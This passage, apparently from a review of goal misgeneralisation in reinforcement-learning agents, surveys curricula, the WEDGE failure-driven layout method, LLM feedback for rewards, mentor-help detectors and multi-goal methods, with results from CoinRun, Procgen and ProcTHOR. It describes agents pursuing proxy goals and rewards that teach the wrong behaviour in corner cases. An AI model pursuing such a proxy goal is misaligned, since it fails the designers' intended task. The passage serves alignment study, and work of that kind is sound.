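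*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses learnability instead, citing evidence that training on it often works better than training on positive value loss or maximum Monte Carlo. Learnability is highest when a policy succeeds half the time, so this method favours levels the policy can sometimes solve but hasn't mastered. Such levels are useful for improving a skill, but a robot that always drives to B has a learnability of 0 in the layout with the goal in F, where its regret is highest. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems* raises the same concern about difficult levels that are solvable but not yet solved. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that nobody had studied learnability as a remedy for goal misgeneralisation.

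### Levels and rewards that the designer has to supply

A good regret estimate helps only if the program encounters a distinguishing level. When none of the generated levels were distinguishing, PLR⊥ and the restricted version of ACCEL had none to amplify. Even then, a version of ACCEL whose edits could move the cheese anywhere filled its buffer with distinguishing levels. On the six-room floor plan, a program that edits only the doorways would never produce a layout that reveals a robot's preference for room B.

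The designer therefore still decides which proxies training can expose by choosing what the layout generator may vary. Engineers who already suspect a proxy can widen the generator by hand, as Langosco and colleagues did by misplacing 2% of the coins and Jestel and colleagues did by mixing four map generators. A regret-based search is more useful when a broad generator already produces layouts that expose the proxy, but too rarely for ordinary training.

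The reward also has to be correct in those rare layouts. Suppose the designers again give the arrival bonus whenever the robot stops within a straight-line distance of 3 m from the goal. In a few layouts, the robot can get this bonus from the wrong side of a wall. A robot that takes the proper route gets the bonus later, so it has some regret under the reward as written. If this regret is among the highest, the program selects these layouts and trains the robot to stop at the wall. Domain randomisation would also include them, but only at their usual frequency. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that rewards are often wrong in such corner cases, and suggest methods that treat the true goal as uncertain there.

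### Layouts built from an agent's own failures

In scanned or generated houses, engineers can also start from the failures of a policy that has already trained. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *From Failures to Learnable Worlds*, developed a method called WEDGE for agents that search a house for a named object. It works as follows:

1. Run the agent in a set of test houses and record its successes and failures.
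2. Give a language model 15 successes and 15 failures, and ask it to write short programs that measure possible causes.
3. Test each measure on all the episodes. Among other requirements, success must differ by at least 10 percentage points between the third with the lowest values and the third with the highest.
4. Take the measure with the largest difference and build new episodes with unfavourable values, by moving the object, the start or the walls.
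5. Run the agent five times in each new episode, keep those it solves two or three times, and train on them.

Three agents were tested in ProcTHOR, which generates simulated houses. The first was trained with DD-PPO, a version of PPO that runs on many machines. Its main weakness was sensitivity to target visibility, the share of standing positions in the object's room from which the object is visible. Its success rate differed by 28.5 points between the thirds with the highest and lowest visibility.

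Uni-NaVid, a video-based navigation model, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same main weakness, which was the share of the shortest path that lies before the first view of the goal. The differences were 37.3 points for Uni-NaVid and 37.6 for Gemini. If a robot on the six-room floor plan drives from A to B and first sees the goal from the centre of E, this share is 8 m out of 12 m, or 67%.

The next table gives success rates after further training. The comparison methods used the same number of episodes, chosen either at random or only because the agent had often failed in them. Gemini's weights stayed fixed, so it received worked examples in its prompt instead. HM3D consists of scans of real buildings.

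| Agent and test houses | Before | Random | Often failed | WEDGE, one round | WEDGE, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DD-PPO agent, ProcTHOR | 82.1% | 82.3% | 82.4% | 85.4% | 85.6% |
| Uni-NaVid, ProcTHOR | 51.6% | 46.6% | 53.1% | 54.5% | 55.7% |
| Uni-NaVid, HM3D | 69.2% | 67.1% | 69.0% | 71.4% | 73.4% |
| Gemini, ProcTHOR | 41.0% | 40.7% | 41.8% | 43.7% | 44.3% |
| Gemini, HM3D | 57.9% | 58.0% | 60.9% | 63.5% | 64.2% |

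WEDGE did best in every row, but the gains are modest. Each Gemini score comes from 300 episodes and has a standard error of nearly 3 points, so Gemini's 3.3-point gain in ProcTHOR could be due to chance. The results for the other two agents come from more episodes and are somewhat stronger evidence.

A difference in success doesn't prove that poor visibility causes the failures, since paths with a long blind stretch probably tend to be longer overall. The retraining results do suggest that visibility matters. Gemini improved by 7.0 points in episodes with long blind paths and hardly at all in the others, as one would expect if the training had addressed the right problem.

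New layouts alone didn't improve Uni-NaVid. Training only on newly generated episodes gave 51.3%, slightly below the original 51.6%, and training only on suitable existing episodes gave 49.2%. Training on both gave the 54.5% in the table.

These weaknesses look like capability failures. The agents had trouble finding objects that were hard to see, and there is no sign they were looking for something else. WEDGE could in principle detect some wrong goals, because its measurements include the number of rooms that plausibly contain the object but don't. But its filter would probably discard the most revealing layouts. If an agent succeeds in 2% of its runs because it normally goes to the wrong room, the chance of two or three successes in five runs is only 0.4%.

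The method also needs failures to start from, and a robot that always drives to B never fails if the goal is in B in every test house.

### Asking a language model what could go wrong

A language model can suggest a possible wrong goal before the agent has failed. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, tested this in the Procgen maze with the cheese near the upper right corner. They trained a mouse for two thirds of its 75 million training steps, then gave GPT-4 Turbo a description of the task and a sample of the mouse's routes, and asked how the goal might fail to generalise. In 80% of queries, the response included the problem that the mouse couldn't distinguish the cheese from its location.

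This result is useful but less impressive than the figure suggests. The prompt said that training had gone well and asked specifically about failures in other settings. One published answer lists the cheese's location as one of eight possible problems, along with changing walls and irregular mazes, so an engineer would still have to decide which ones to test.

The researchers then placed the cheese anywhere in new mazes, recorded 158 of the mouse's routes, and had GPT-4 compare 1,800 pairs of them. They fitted a reward to its preferences with the formula Brown and Young used for pairs of objects, taking each route's total reward as its score. Finally, they trained the mouse with this reward in the original mazes for the remaining steps.

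The mouse's test reward improved for seven of the ten training region sizes tested. It didn't improve when the cheese was always exactly in the corner, because even a perfect reward for cheese can't distinguish reaching the cheese from reaching the corner in those mazes.

Nait El Barj and Sautory wanted a method for cases where engineers can't change the training environment or don't have a reward for the new one. In a simulator where engineers can change the mazes and have the true reward, it would be simpler to follow GPT-4's suggestion and train the mouse in the varied mazes with that reward.

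GPT-4 was right 77% of the time about whether a route reached the cheese, compared with 50% for guessing, but it solved only 10% of mazes itself. A 23% error rate is high for a source of rewards, and a systematic error could teach the mouse a new proxy.

### Asking for help

If layouts that expose a wrong goal appear only after deployment, an agent could ask for help when it notices a difference. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested this in CoinRun with an agent that had trained with every coin at the right-hand end of the level. In 1,000 levels with coins elsewhere, the agent could ask a second agent, which had trained on such levels, to choose its next move.

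With the first methods, the agent asked for help when it was unsure which action to take. This helped it collect more coins, but it mostly asked at the far right wall, after it had already passed the coin. It rarely asked when it came to a coin in the middle of the level, because it was confident about running right.

Trinh and colleagues then used a program that detects unusual game images or unusual internal features of the agent. This worked better, especially with the internal features. But asking the expert at random moments worked about as well as these detectors and clearly better than asking when the agent was unsure, probably because it brought in the expert throughout the level.

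The researchers tested whether better timing was possible by training a program on the test levels to decide when to ask. Given the images, it asked in 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. Given only the agent's internal features, it asked in 6.1% of steps when the coin was visible and 13.4% when it wasn't, mostly near ledges. Both versions did far better than asking at random.

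Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent's features don't represent the coin at all. That may be too strong, since a program can do well near ledges without using everything the features contain, and Langosco and colleagues found that the coin slightly affected a similar agent's movements. Probing the features for the coin would test this more directly. If Trinh and colleagues are right, engineers need a separate detector that examines the camera images, because the policy may have discarded the information that should trigger a request.

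*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) extended this problem to a benchmark with several kinds of environment, in which the agent never interacts with the expert during training.

### Keeping several possible goals

Another approach is to keep more than one explanation of the training reward. *CoinRun* (2023), named after the game, considers two candidates, "get the coin" and "go to the right", which agree in every training level. Its agent then keeps learning, without rewards, in levels where the coin is somewhere else. The ACE algorithm compares these levels with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and looks for features that could separate the candidates. The paper reports that the resulting agent pursued the coin.

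New levels without rewards can reveal that two candidate goals lead to different behavior, but not which goal the designers intended. Any preference for the coin has to come from the algorithm's assumptions or from a person. On the six-room floor plan, the robot's engineers could identify the intended goal by saying where the robot should go in a single layout with the goal in F. Ensuring that the intended goal is among the candidates is harder, since an algorithm that considers only "room B" and "the room above E" would have no basis for requesting that answer.
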